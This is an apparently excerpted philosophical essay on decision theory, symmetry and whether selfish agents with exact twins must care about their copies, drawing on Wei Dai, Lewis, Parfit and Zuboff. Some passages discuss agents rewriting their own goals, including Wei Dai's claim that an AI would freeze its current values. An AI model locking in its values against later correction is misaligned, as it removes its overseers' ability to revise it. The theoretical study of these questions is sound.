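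The two formulas agree when the twins are exact, the agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of them, and no observation has yet distinguished one from the others. Until then, an egoist acts as if it cared about all the twins, because it doesn't know which one it is. To keep acting that way once it knows, it needs a reason to stick to the ranking it had before.

### The copying case

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, gave a possible reason in a comment under his LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?*. In his example, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy.

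| Choice | Egoist before copying | Choosing copy, if selfish | Averaged goal, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for the chooser | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 units for the other copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before the copying, the egoist expects to become either copy with equal probability, so it wants the chooser to give away the two units. The chooser, who now knows which copy it is, takes the single unit for itself. Because the earlier egoist can foresee this, Wei Dai concludes that it would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent before the copying. An agent with the averaged goal has no such reason to change itself, because it ranks the options the same way before and after the copying.

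The result depends on the probability p that the egoist gives to becoming the chooser. Taking the unit is worth p to the egoist and being generous is worth 2(1 − p), so it wants the chooser to be generous only if p is below 2/3. At p = 0.9, these values are 0.9 and 0.2, so the egoist prefers that the chooser take the unit.

A commenter on LessWrong drew the general conclusion that a very smart agent would rewrite its goal before seeing any observations. Its new goal would be a weighted sum of the selfish utilities of all its copies, with its prior probabilities of being each copy as the weights. To see why, let a *policy* specify an action for every observation that any copy might make, and let pᵢ be the prior probability of being copy i. Before it observes anything, the egoist values a policy at

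Σ pᵢ · (the expected payoff of copy i if every copy follows the policy).

An updateless agent keeps following the policy that scores best by this formula, whatever it later observes. So a selfish agent that becomes updateless behaves exactly like an agent whose goal has always been Σ pᵢvᵢ, which contains no "I". When the prior probabilities are equal, this goal is the orbit average, and the agent still cares about its copies after it learns which copy it is.

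But the weights still come from a prior. An updateless agent with p = 0.9 would permanently care nine times as much about the copy that gets the choice. An averaging agent cannot weight the copies unequally when the model allows either one to be the chooser. An updateless agent needs a further assumption about its prior, something like INDIFFERENCE, to get equal weights.

The argument is most persuasive when there was an earlier self. In the copying case, that self had an interest in how both copies would act and could influence it. Two twins who have always existed separately, like the inhabitants of Castor and Pollux, have no such ancestor. Under updateless decision theory, they would follow the policy they would have chosen in a state of ignorance that neither was ever in. An egoist can refuse to be bound by that hypothetical choice, for the same reason that it can refuse to adopt the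 ranking of Harsanyi's observer.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks how a selfish agent could work, and distinguishes three designs:

1. The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions, as in AIXI.
2. Its utility depends on the state of the world and never changes. When the agent comes into existence, its utility function already contains a detailed enough description of the agent to pick it out.
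3. Its utility depends on the state of the world but changes with experience. The agent begins by caring about everyone, and each time it makes an observation, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

He argues that the perception-based and changing designs are not *reflectively consistent*. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would keep its goal and way of deciding even when it could replace them. He tests this with a thought experiment called the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. Before the toss, the agent would want to be the kind that pays, but after tails, paying only loses it money. In the comments, Wei Dai considers a simplified AIXI that assigns probability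 1/2 to each of two environments, one for heads and one for tails. Once it learns that the coin landed tails, it assigns probability 1 to the tails environment and refuses to pay.

The copying case has the same structure, except that the chooser learns which copy it is rather than how a coin landed. Wei Dai offered it because some readers doubted that the counterfactual mugging had a right answer.

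He objects that the fixed design doesn't fit human beings, who are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. Exact twins also can't use it to stay selfish, because any description drawn from the model's structure fits all of them.

Under the changing design, two twins care about each other as much as about themselves as long as they have made the same observations. They stop doing so when one sees a red card and the other a blue one. An agent with this design values the twins as a selfish agent would if it thought it was equally likely to be either one, and it changes its values whenever the selfish agent would change its credences.

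If such an agent can rewrite itself, the values it ends up with depend on when it does so. Wei Dai observes that it would freeze its current values and become an agent of the fixed kind. The chooser in the copying case would therefore lock in its selfishness, whereas its ancestor would have locked in equal concern for both copies. He adds that a person might instead regard the change in values as a mistake and try to reverse it, and that someone who returns to the values they had before their first observation is no longer selfish.

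Wei Dai generalized the claim in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), whose first listed open problem is that "Indexical values are not reflectively consistent." Updateless decision theory, or UDT, avoids the problem by definition, because its utility function takes as input a world with no individual singled out, so an indexical goal cannot be written down for it. But humans seem to have such goals, and Dai does not claim to know what they should do about them.

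Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of agents, replied that it always makes sense for an agent to commit in advance to caring about its copies. She compared indexical values to hyperbolic discounting, in which people prefer a larger, later reward until a smaller one is close at hand. In both cases, copies of the agent at different times or in different places disagree, and she expects rational copies to negotiate a common goal. Whether this kind of inconsistency gives an egoist a reason to abandon egoism is a separate dispute.

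### When selfish and averaging twins behave alike

Selfish twins can act exactly like averaging ones if their choices are linked. In a symmetric game, swapping the players' strategies swaps their payoffs. So if both twins must use the same strategy, including the same probabilities if they choose at random, they have the same expected payoff, which is also the group average. A strategy that is best for one selfish twin is therefore best for the average, which is why Armstrong's identical copies could pay the same price under psychological selfishness and averaging.

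If the twins choose independently, the goals can lead to opposite actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A selfish twin defects, because it then gets 5 instead of 3 if its twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its twin defects. An averaging twin values an outcome with one defector at 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. It cooperates, because the average is then 3 instead of 2.5 if its twin cooperates, and 2.5 instead of 1 if its twin defects.

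Now suppose the twins must cooperate with the same probability p, with separate random draws. The expected payoff for each is

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1. Selfish twins then cooperate as well, although neither cares about the other. So cooperation between copies doesn't reveal what their goals are. The copying case is a better test, since only one copy acts and no matching choice by the other can repay it for giving up its unit.

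Cooperation is not always the best common strategy. If a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5, the expected payoff becomes

3p² + 7p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 5p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 5/6, where each twin expects about 3.08. This is slightly better than the 3 they would get from certain cooperation, because an outcome with a single defector now has an average of 3.5.

| Lone defector's payoff | How the twins choose | Selfish twins | Averaging twins |
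|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Independently | Defect, 1 each | Cooperate, 3 each |
| 5 | Same probability | Cooperate, 3 each | Cooperate, 3 each |
| 7 | Independently | Defect, 1 each | Can settle on p = 5/6, about 3.08 each |
| 7 | Same probability | p = 5/6, about 3.08 each | p = 5/6, about 3.08 each |

With a payoff of 7 and independent choices, averaging twins have several equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither twin can do better by changing only its own. The only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is cooperating with probability 5/6. If one twin follows it, the other does equally well by cooperating, with an expected average of 3 · 5/6 + 3.5 · 1/6 ≈ 3.08, or by defecting, with 3.5 · 5/6 + 1 · 1/6 ≈ 3.08. So averaging twins can reach the best common strategy even when nothing forces them to use the same one.

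They could do better still if exactly one of them defected, for an average of 3.5. In her reply to *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy suggests that similar agents can solve such problems with a shared coin, or by taking turns based on whether the time is odd or even. That is not enough for exact twins, because the time does not determine which of them should defect on even turns, and if both follow the same rule they will defect together. They would have to break the tie themselves, for instance by each tossing a coin until the results differ and letting the one with heads defect. Before the tosses, each twin expects 3.5 from this plan under either goal. Afterwards, a selfish twin with tails would rather defect and get 1 than cooperate and get 0. An averaging twin with tails cooperates, because defecting would reduce the average from 3.5 to 1.

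## Can an agent keep a selfish goal without violating the symmetry?

A selfish twin that defects after losing a coin toss has a consistent goal, so there must be some way to write it down. The twin could add a second input to its utility function that specifies which twin it is, or find something in the model that distinguishes it from the others. If it can do neither, it could pick one of the twins at random or leave some outcomes unranked.

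### Values that move with the agent

Let u(w, i) be the value of world w to individual i. The pair (w, i) is a centred world, meaning a world with one individual marked, and the selfish goal is u(w, i) = vᵢ(w). For the twins, the world (10, 0) is worth 10 if A is the marked individual and 0 if B is.

A symmetry g now has to move the mark along with everything else, so it sends (w, i) to (gw, gi). Payoffs move with the individuals who receive them, which gives

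u(gw, gi) = v_{gi}(gw) = vᵢ(w) = u(w, i).

The selfish goal is therefore already invariant. If the agent applies the Reynolds operator to it, the goal doesn't change, because every term in the mean is the same. The agent gets an average over the twins only if the symmetries move the world while the mark stays on A, so that the terms are u(gw, A).

The mark gives the goal translation its third input, the individual doing the translating. De Blanc's map would then send (a, b) to the old state "my payoff is a" for A and to "my payoff is b" for B.

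The symmetry still rules out some goals. For example, the twins cannot both have the goal "A's payoff, whoever I am", because exchanging them turns it into a goal about B. But the symmetry also allows goals that aren't purely selfish. A twin could give its own payoff any weight α and the other twin's payoff the weight 1 − α, as long as both twins use the same α. Then A values (10, 0) at 10α and (6, 6) at 6, and prefers (10, 0) if α is above 0.6. The only reason to choose α = 1 is that the old goal was about the agent's own payoff.

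In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) argued that some desires need this second input. Philosophers usually took the object of a desire to be a proposition, which Lewis understood as a set of possible worlds. He replaced propositions with properties that the agent wants to have. In his best-known example, two gods know exactly which world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, although he has no further fact about the world to learn.

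Lewis then supposes that both gods want to inhabit exactly that world, and that neither cares which god he is. If one came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than before, but not a different world. Lewis calls such attitudes *de se*, meaning "about oneself".

Lewis compares his proposal to one that W. V. Quine considered, about a cat that wants to escape a dog by getting onto a roof. A world may contain one such cat on a roof and another in a dog's jaws. If the cat's desires and fears are about worlds, this world is both what it wants and what it fears. Quine's solution was to mark a point in each world, at the centre of gravity of the cat's pineal gland. Lewis suggests marking an inhabitant instead. The outcome (10, 0) poses the same problem for a selfish twin, since it contains both a twin with ten and a twin with nothing.

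Lewis says very little in decision theory has to change. Probabilities and utilities attach to centred worlds, and the agent maximises expected utility as before. His example is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac who has worked out that he is lost either in Stanford's library, where the way out is down, or in Harvard's Widener Library, where it is up. Another amnesiac is lost in the other library. If both go down, the one at Stanford gets out and the one at Widener doesn't. So a single world contains a good case and a bad case for Lingens, and a function that gives each world one value cannot give the two cases different values.

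This approach works whether (10, 0) and (0, 10) are one world or two. Lewis grants, for the sake of argument, that a second world exists where the gods have traded places. A god could know that he is not in that world and still not know which mountain he is on. On either view, the selfish goal assigns 10 to being the winner and 0 to being the loser.

The drawback is that the twins rank the same worlds differently. Two copies of a program with the goal "gain resources" contain the same function u, but each copy supplies itself as the second input. In John Perry's account of belief, which Lewis discusses, a belief has two objects. One is a function from the believer to a claim about that believer, and the other is the function's output. If we extend this account to goals, the copies share the function, but its outputs are different rankings of worlds.

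This disagreement can leave both twins worse off. Suppose the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), and a coin flip decides which twin chooses. A would choose (10, 0) and B would choose (0, 10), so each expects 5, but each would get 6 if they agreed on (6, 6). The ranking can also change when a twin learns which copy it is, as in Wei Dai's copying case.

The mark also raises a philosophical worry. A centred world marks an individual, but A must still take that individual to be itself. If this were another fact in the model, the model would need another mark to express it. *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015) points out that Lewis treats the relation between a thinker and the properties it ascribes to itself as fundamental, and objects that this requires an almost Cartesian starting point. The worry is less serious for a machine, because its program can evaluate u for whichever body its outputs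 control.

Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, argues that an agent can act without thoughts about itself, though not without thoughts about the present moment. He defends an example from Ofra Magidor, who intends that Oxfam receive a donation and reaches into her pocket for a banknote. Her intention is about Oxfam, and processes below the level of intention select the movements, so she needs no intention about herself. If he is right, acting doesn't guarantee that an agent has a centre for its goals to use, and it can pursue the twins' average without any "I" in its goals. An agent can still have centred values, but acting doesn't commit it to them.

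### An action channel as a mark

The model may also contain something that distinguishes the agent from its twin. The most natural candidate is the connection between the agent's decisions and one particular body. De Blanc represents each action x by a transition matrix Tˣ, whose columns stand for the current state and whose rows stand for the next one. If P is the matrix that rearranges the states, P is a symmetry only if

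P Tˣ P⁻¹ = Tˣ for every action x.

The sensor probabilities must also stay the same.

Suppose each twin has a balance of 0 or 1, and list the states as 00, 10, 01 and 11, with A's balance first. The agent controls A's body. Its action "earn" sets A's balance to 1, and its action "wait" changes nothing. Swapping the twins exchanges the states 10 and 01. The matrix for "earn", before and after the swap, is

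```
 T(earn)         P T(earn) P⁻¹

0 0 0 0            0 0 0 0
1 1 0 0            0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0            1 0 1 0
0 0 1 1            0 1 0 1
```

Earning takes state 00 to 10 in the left matrix but to 01 in the right one, where A's decision would pay B. The matrices differ, so the swap is not a symmetry and the averaging argument does not apply.

This remains true if B also acts. In such a model, B's behaviour is part of the environment. Suppose B earns with probability q at each step. The swap then preserves the matrix for "earn" only if q = 1 and the matrix for "wait" only if q = 0, so it can't preserve both.

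If q = 0 and the agent senses only A's balance, the model has one nontrivial symmetry, which swaps the values 0 and 1 of B's balance. A label-free translation must then ignore B's balance, so the agent's goal can only be about A. Symmetry would make this agent selfish even if it had started out caring about both balances. This result depends on B doing nothing, since the symmetry disappears if q is above 0.

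The swap becomes a symmetry again only in an outside description. This description lists both twins' actions, so the swap can exchange "A earns and B waits" with "A waits and B earns".

The mark also depends on how the agent understands its own decisions. Suppose it regards itself as a program that runs in both bodies, so that when it decides to earn, both twins earn. The action then takes every state to 11, and swapping the twins leaves the matrix unchanged. A causal decision theorist would ignore what happens in the other body and so has a mark, but an agent that links its decision to its copy's, as Armstrong's theory recommends, may have none.

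The action channel does not remove the disagreement between the twins, because B builds the mirror-image model in which its own actions feed B. It also makes the goal depend on the wiring. If A's goal were the payoff of whichever body its actions control, A would begin to serve B once an engineer reconnected A's outputs to B's body. Some egoists would accept this as what "me" means, while others would call it a mistake.

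### Does a mark need a justification?

McFadzean's companion paper, *Against the Recovery of Egoism*, argues that no distinguishing property can rescue egoism and that all attempts to use one have the same structure. The egoist names a property, asserts that exactly one individual has it, values only that individual, and dismisses cases where the property is not unique. McFadzean objects to the last step because a coherent agent cannot ignore possible refinements of its own model.

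| Proposed mark | McFadzean's objection |
|---|---|
| Causal continuity | If an agent branches in two, both branches continue it |
| Being the original | With simulations and resets, histories that fit the same predictions can disagree about which instance came first |
| Location | Value would depend on coordinates, although physical laws do not |
| Amount of computation | This spreads value over several instances, so there is no longer a single "me" |
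| Physical substrate | Several instances may share it, or the agent may discover more that do |

The objection to causal continuity is strong for an agent that is about to branch. Seen from outside, both branches continue the agent, and defining "me" as "the one that continues *me*" is circular. After the branching, though, each branch has its own line of causes and effects, and its action channel connects it only to that line.

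The objection about location repeats the analogy with coordinates and has the same weakness. If a building has only one window, "the twin nearest the window" picks out the same twin in every coordinate system.

Mathematically, a mark only has to exist to break the symmetry. A crack in one wall is enough to stop both the Reynolds operator and the theorem in *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism* from applying, even if nobody would think a crack is a good reason to care about someone.

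However, the goal is *selfish* only if the mark is connected to the agent in the right way. Suppose A cares about "the twin next to the cracked wall". If somebody repairs that wall and cracks the other one, A's concern moves to B. A was never really an egoist, because it cared about whichever twin was next to the cracked wall. An action channel is a better mark because it connects the agent to the individual whose choices it makes. An egoist only has to show that the channel correctly identifies what the old goal meant by "me", not that it is a morally relevant difference.

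A mark may also have to be large. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023) prove in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks* that if an equivariant function's output changes by at most k times as much as its input does, a symmetry that changes the input only slightly can change the output only slightly.

We can apply this to a translation rule that gives A's own payoff the weight α and B's payoff the weight 1 − α. Swapping the twins changes each weight by |2α − 1|. If d measures how much the swap changes the model, then

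|2α − 1| ≤ kd.

A hairline crack makes d tiny, so α must stay close to 1/2. The Reynolds operator violates this condition because A's weight jumps from 1/2 to 1 as soon as any crack appears. An agent that thinks small differences should have small effects would have to replace the operator with a smoother rule. The action channel is a much larger mark than a crack, since in the matrices above the swap gives three of the four starting states entirely different next states.

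McFadzean's other reply is that an agent must allow for the possibility that its marks fail. According to the notes, the agent's valuation has to be robust to any symmetry with nonzero probability under its best model. The agent could still pursue its own payoff in models where a mark exists, and the average payoff in models where none does. If it gives a probability p to having an exact twin, it values (10, 0) at 10(1 − p) + 5p = 10 − 5p, and (6, 6) at 6. It therefore prefers the selfish option when p is below 0.8.

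Kaba and Ravanbakhsh show that if a finite group acts on lists of real numbers by linear maps, and only its identity leaves every list unchanged, then the lists that some other element leaves unchanged have measure zero. A model with parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore almost surely have no exact twins. But they warn against concluding that symmetry is unimportant, because many inputs are discrete and symmetric ones are often especially common due to their special properties. Both points apply to two copies of a program in two simulated rooms, since a designer may have specified the rooms with the same file.

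Even a large mark is useless if the agent's goals can depend only on the unordered list of payoffs. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar effect in networks designed so that their features do not depend on the order of the inputs. Such features are symmetric even when the input is not. An egoist would have to reject this restriction on its goals before it could use any mark.

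### Choosing a twin at random

An agent that finds no mark may try to pick one twin anyway. An equivariant function can't do this, because its output has at least the symmetry of its input. Physicists call this theorem Curie's principle, after Pierre Curie, who stated a version of it in 1894. If swapping the twins leaves the input model unchanged, it must also leave the output unchanged. The output therefore can't be A's selfish goal, because the swap turns that goal into B's.

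Putting the twins in a standard order first does not help. *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (2023) shows that no equivariant rule can assign a unique standard position to an input that has symmetries of its own, because nothing in the input distinguishes one of the symmetric arrangements from the others.

Kaba and Ravanbakhsh propose *relaxed equivariance*. If a rearrangement g transforms the input, it must also transform the output, but only up to a symmetry of the input. Such a rule can return A's goal or B's goal for the symmetric model without choosing at random. They motivate the idea by describing the leftover transformations as "meaningless", which is reasonable when a network has to choose between equally good solutions to a puzzle. For a selfish twin, however, the leftover transformation determines which twin gets ten.

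The outcome also depends on the model each twin gives the rule. If both use the same written model, with A listed first, a fixed rule that selects the first individual makes them both pursue A's payoff, so only A remains selfish. If each twin lists itself first, both remain selfish, but the first position in the list then marks which individual is "I", and the twins are using centred worlds.

In *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025) use chance instead. In one example, a network has to turn benzene, which has sixfold rotational symmetry, into dichlorobenzene, which doesn't. No equivariant function can do this, but a function can return an equivariant *probability distribution* over outputs, and each sample from it can break the symmetry. They prove that one can represent every equivariant distribution with an equivariant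 function that also takes random noise and a random choice among the transformations that carry a standard version of the input to the actual one.

The distribution gives each twin's selfish goal a probability of 1/2, so the procedure is label-free in distribution. Curie's principle applies to the distribution, so the odds must be equal. A twin cannot bias the coin in its own favour, even slightly, without a mark that identifies which side is its own.

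The result is not reliable selfishness. Suppose A alone makes the choice and tosses a fair coin to decide whose payoff to pursue. The table gives the expected payoffs of A and B, in that order.

| Options | A is selfish | A picks a twin at random | A averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (6, 6) | (10, 0) | (8, 3) | (6, 6) |
| (0, 10) or (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (3, 8) | (6, 6) |
| (10, 0), (0, 10) or (6, 6) | (10, 0) | (5, 5) | (6, 6) |

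With the options in the first row, A does better by tossing the coin than by averaging. In the mirror-image case in the second row, it does worse, because it might choose ten for B and nothing for itself. If A is equally likely to face either case, it expects 8 from selfishness, 6 from averaging and 5.5 from tossing the coin.

More generally, a random choice between the twins' goals cannot produce a higher average payoff than averaging, because an agent that averages always picks the option with the highest average payoff. If every set of options is as likely as its mirror image, A's expected payoff equals that average, so even from a selfish point of view A would never expect to gain by replacing averaging with the coin toss. The only advantage of the coin toss is that it gives the agent a goal about one individual.

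In a section of *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), Hannah Lawrence, YuQing Xie and Tess Smidt distinguish two ways to understand a symmetric input that needs a less symmetric output. Either some information is missing, or all the less symmetric outputs are equally valid. Choosing at random makes sense in the second case, which is how an outsider who has to assign a selfish goal to an unmarked twin might see the problem. But from A's point of view, only one of the goals is right, so A has more reason to look for the missing information than to choose at random.

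### Leaving lopsided outcomes unranked

The agent could also keep both selfish goals, v_A and v_B, instead of choosing one reading of "me", and prefer one outcome to another only if it is better under both. The pair of goals keeps the symmetry even though each goal alone breaks it, as with the set {1, −1} in Xie and Smidt's example.

An agent of this kind prefers (7, 7) to (6, 6), since both readings rank it higher. It has no preference between (10, 0) and (6, 6), because v_A ranks the first higher and v_B the second. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever option received a small bonus, while this agent still doesn't rank (10, 1) against (6, 6).

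Invariance can fill some of the gaps without averaging. The two readings rank (10, 3) and (2, 9) in opposite orders. But if mirror-image outcomes are equally good, (10, 3) is as good as (3, 10), which is better than (2, 9) for both twins. So the agent can prefer (10, 3) to (2, 9). The same method cannot rank (10, 0) against (6, 6), since neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) is better or worse than (6, 6) for both twins.

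The agent must still choose between unranked options, and careless choices can harm it. Suppose it exchanges (6, 6) for (10, 0), and then (10, 0) for (5, 5), because it has no preference against either exchange. It has gone from 6 each to 5 each, which is worse on both readings. The agent can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse than that on both readings, but then its choices depend on its history as well as on the available outcomes.

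De Blanc suggests that a designer could specify a single model with utilities for only some of its states, and leave the agent to generalise to the rest. In the twins' case, the old goal gives a value to every state where both twins receive the same payoff, because "my payoff" is then the same whichever twin "my" refers to. States where the payoffs differ have no value yet. The agent could extend the goal to them by using the average payoff, the better-off twin's payoff or the worse-off twin's payoff. An agent that leaves these states unranked avoids an arbitrary extension, but its goal gives it no guidance whenever its choice helps one twin at the other's expense.

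## Is a goal about all the twins acceptable, or does it refute the argument?

An egoist who accepts all four premises will take ten units of pain to spare a distant twin eleven. One can treat this as a discovery about selfishness or as evidence that a premise is false. Those who accept the conclusion can draw on Derek Parfit, Arnold Zuboff, and Armstrong's work on Sleeping Beauty, which all argue that selfishness is less secure than it looks. Their arguments weaken egoism, but none of them leads to a goal that averages over the twins.

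### Parfit on division

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a machine that records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and builds an exact Replica on Mars. A newer machine does not destroy his body but damages his heart, leaving him with only days to live, during which he can talk to the Replica by video. Parfit denies that this prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death, although it is natural to assume that it is, since the man on Mars is somebody else. His main reason comes from another imaginary case.

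In that case, which he calls My Division, surgeons move the two halves of his brain into two other bodies, and both recipients wake up. Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, summarises his argument as follows:

1. He would not be identical to each of the two resulting people.
2. His relation to each of them would contain what matters, that is, whatever gives him reason to care about a future person as he cares about his own future.
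3. So identity cannot be what matters.

To support the claim about what matters, he supposes that the surgeons transplant one half of his brain and destroy the other. He thinks that, on any plausible view, the survivor would be him. When both halves survive, his relation to each recipient is intrinsically the same as his relation to that lone survivor. The only reason it is not identity is that he has the same relation to somebody else, and one person cannot be two people.

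Mark Johnston accepts that each relation would contain what matters but rejects the conclusion that identity isn't what matters. He argues that it is indeterminate whether Parfit would be one of the recipients, and that identity could still matter wherever it is determinate. Parfit replies that if a relation contains what matters, and it is an empty question whether that relation is identity, then identity can't be what makes it matter. Peter Unger would disagree that nothing is missing, because he thinks division brings a regrettable "loss of focus".

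Even if Parfit is right, his argument gives little support to concern for a twin. He points out that psychological continuity is transitive only in one direction in time. The person before the division is continuous with both recipients, but the recipients are not continuous with each other. So the earlier person has a reason to care about both, as in Wei Dai's copying case, but the argument gives neither recipient a reason to care about the other. Twins who have always lived apart are no more closely related than the recipients are.

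If Parfit's relation to each recipient contains everything that matters, each should presumably get the full weight that a lone survivor would have had, so the argument supports summing over recipients rather than giving them equal shares of a fixed total. Averaging would halve the weight of each recipient merely because the other exists. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* describe personal identity as psychological continuity and connectedness plus uniqueness, and list four views of what happens to the value of the relation without uniqueness: it could lose all its value, become slightly less valuable, become slightly more valuable, or stay the same. Losing half is not among them. The choice between summing and averaging matters only if the agent also has unselfish goals, such as caring about forests.

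According to *From Parfit to Invariance*, McFadzean thinks that Parfit weakened egoism but still allowed a privileged concern for oneself that does not depend on strict identity. That seems fair. McFadzean's own theorem was meant to rule out this concern, but he denies that any rule of aggregation follows from it, so the two arguments together still don't determine how much weight a twin should get.

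### Zuboff's single subject

Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, reaches a much stronger conclusion, that all conscious beings are the same person. He imagines two brains on an operating table, yours and an exact duplicate, and electrodes give both the same stimulation. A scientist swaps a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other. It would be odd to think you have moved to the other end of the table, or that a quarter of you has. The scientist then swaps the remaining quarters one at a time, and each swap seems as harmless as the one before.

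At the end, each brain's material is where the other's was. If the scientist had picked up the two brains and swapped them, the result would have been the same, but we would have said that you had moved. Zuboff finds it implausible that the history alone could determine whether you moved. He concludes that there was only one subject all along, present in both brains, just as *Huckleberry Finn* is one novel however many copies a shop has.

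This reasoning assumes that you must be wholly at one end of the table or the other, unless you are at both. Parfit's Combined Spectrum suggests another possibility. In it, scientists replace more and more of Parfit's cells with different ones, until the person who wakes up is a Replica of Greta Garbo. He concludes that in the middle of this range the question "Would that person be me?" is empty. Parfit (1973) had already argued that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic, because the bodily and mental continuities it consists in come in degrees. If he is right, there may be no fact about where you are after the second exchange, and the puzzle does not force anyone to accept a single subject.

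The brain exchange also covers only duplicates with identical experiences. The selfish twins disagree when one has ten and the other has nothing, and then their experiences presumably differ. To cover this case, Zuboff needs his further claim that a difference in the content of their experiences doesn't make them different people either. He supports it with two arguments. The first is that every experience has the same first-person immediacy, and that this immediacy is what makes an experience "mine". The second is about probability. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm out of about 200 million fertilized the egg at your conception, and the same holds for each of your ancestors. If you would have been any conscious being that came into existence, your existence needed no such luck.

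One objection to this is that only people who beat the odds are around to wonder about them. In Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*, Zuboff replies that, from your point of view, it was still far more probable that the lucky person would be somebody else. He compares you to a sleeper in a huge hotel who wakes up and must work out whether the hosts woke everyone or only one sleeper chosen at random. The sleeper should certainly favour the first hypothesis. But the sleepers all exist before the hosts choose, whereas nobody exists before conception as a candidate for being born, so the analogy needs an extra assumption that a believer in ordinary persons can reject.

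Suppose Zuboff is right anyway. His view extends self-interest to all conscious organisms, so it would give A a reason to care about C, who has no twin. It also leaves the weights open. If payoffs measure experiences, and two identical experiences count as one, then (6, 6) contains a single experience worth 6, while (10, 0) contains two experiences, worth 10 and 0. Adding them up favours (10, 0), and averaging favours (6, 6). (This calculation is not Zuboff's.)

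### Selfishness under revision

Armstrong considers selfishness unstable because agents that can redefine it will want to. He also thinks that an agent's preferences should determine a useful concept of who it is, rather than the other way round. If so, no prior fact about identity forbids or requires a twin to count the other as itself.

Whether an agent has a motive to change its goal depends on when it considers the change. If A knows that it is A and has to choose between (10, 0) and (6, 6), it would get four units less by adopting the average, so its present goal gives it a reason not to change. In the prisoner's dilemma where two selfish twins get 1 each and two averaging twins get 3 each, both would gain by changing together. If A changes alone, it cooperates with a defector and gets nothing. Armstrong's remark is therefore most plausible for an agent that doesn't yet know which twin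 it will be, or whose changes are linked to its twin's. Even then, an egoist that thought it was more likely to be one twin than the other would choose unequal weights.

Wei Dai is less sure that revision is the right response. He ends *Where do selfish values come from?* by asking whether people should freeze their selfish values, rewind them to an earlier state, or keep a decision theory that looks irrational. He argues that an AI would freeze its values, but that humans have more than one option because they judge themselves by something he finds mysterious and calls "normativity" or "philosophy".

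A twin that has just seen a red card could regain its equal concern for both twins by going back to the values it held just before seeing the card. But if it goes all the way back, it also cares about people who never had a twin, and the procedure gives no reason to stop at the agent's orbit.

An agent that keeps the inconsistent theory loses a definite amount, which in the copying case is half a unit in expectation. Wei Dai suggests that someone might accept such losses because they value a decision theory that is not too alien. He doesn't settle the question, and concludes only that selfishness may pose as many philosophical problems as altruism.

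### A defence of self-concern

In *Self Matters*, Guillot and O'Brien (2022) defend the opposite starting point, that the fact that something is happening to *me* is a special reason to care about it. They imagine a trial in which one of ten participants received a drug that will probably cause paralysis. A participant who learns this feels sorry for whoever it was, but learning "it was me" produces a different kind of reaction, which the philosopher Richard Wollheim called a tremor, as opposed to an impact.

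They are answering Kieran Setiya, who argued in 2015 that the first person provides no such reason. For Setiya, I can think of someone as "me" because I know her beliefs, posture and actions without inferring them. He argues that this kind of access to a person doesn't justify caring more about her than about anyone else.

Guillot and O'Brien reply that I am also related to myself through action: if I change something directly in acting, that thing is me. Setiya had considered this possibility, but thought it would give me only an instrumental reason to look after myself, as a tool for achieving my aims. Guillot and O'Brien answer with the example of a woman who types with a paralysed hand by moving it with her other hand. She uses the paralysed hand as a tool, but not the healthy one, whose movement is simply her typing. An agent is normally the source of her aims, not an instrument for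 them, and they argue that valuing anything presupposes valuing the valuer.

Their condition closely resembles the action channel that can distinguish A from B in a model. It helps the egoist by explaining why *this* mark should have something to do with concern, which a crack in the wall did not explain. If they are right, a translation that leaves out which body the agent moves leaves out something relevant to its goal.

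They also concede that self-concern as such does not require putting oneself first, though they think concern for one's own well-being is rational. Self-concern in their sense means that my future matters to me in a different way from yours, which does not imply that mine matters *more*. They quote Wollheim's comparison with insurance: I insure my house and not yours, but this doesn't show that I would rather have yours burn down. A twin with this kind of self-concern could still choose (6, 6). The defence makes it harder to dismiss "me" as a mere label, but it does not give A's own payoff a weight of one.

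### The toothache

Suppose A has a toothache of strength 10 and would give up eight hectares of forest, each worth one unit, to cure it. A then learns that it has an exact twin at the other end of the universe, who is well. Under the orbit average, curing A is now worth only 5, so A keeps the toothache and the forest. If A learns that it is one of a thousand twins, the cure is worth 0.01. It seems absurd that learning about strangers it will never meet could give A less reason to cure its own toothache.

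A defender of averaging can reply that if the twin also has a toothache and a single policy cures both, the average gain is 10, so A's concern doesn't fall. This reply works only when the twins' situations match, which the argument does not require.

Adding the payoffs works better. Curing A is then worth 10 again, and A gives up the forest as before. On this view, A keeps all its concern for itself and gains an equal concern for its twin. The drawback, as with partly selfish goals, is that already impartial goals now give the twins double weight.

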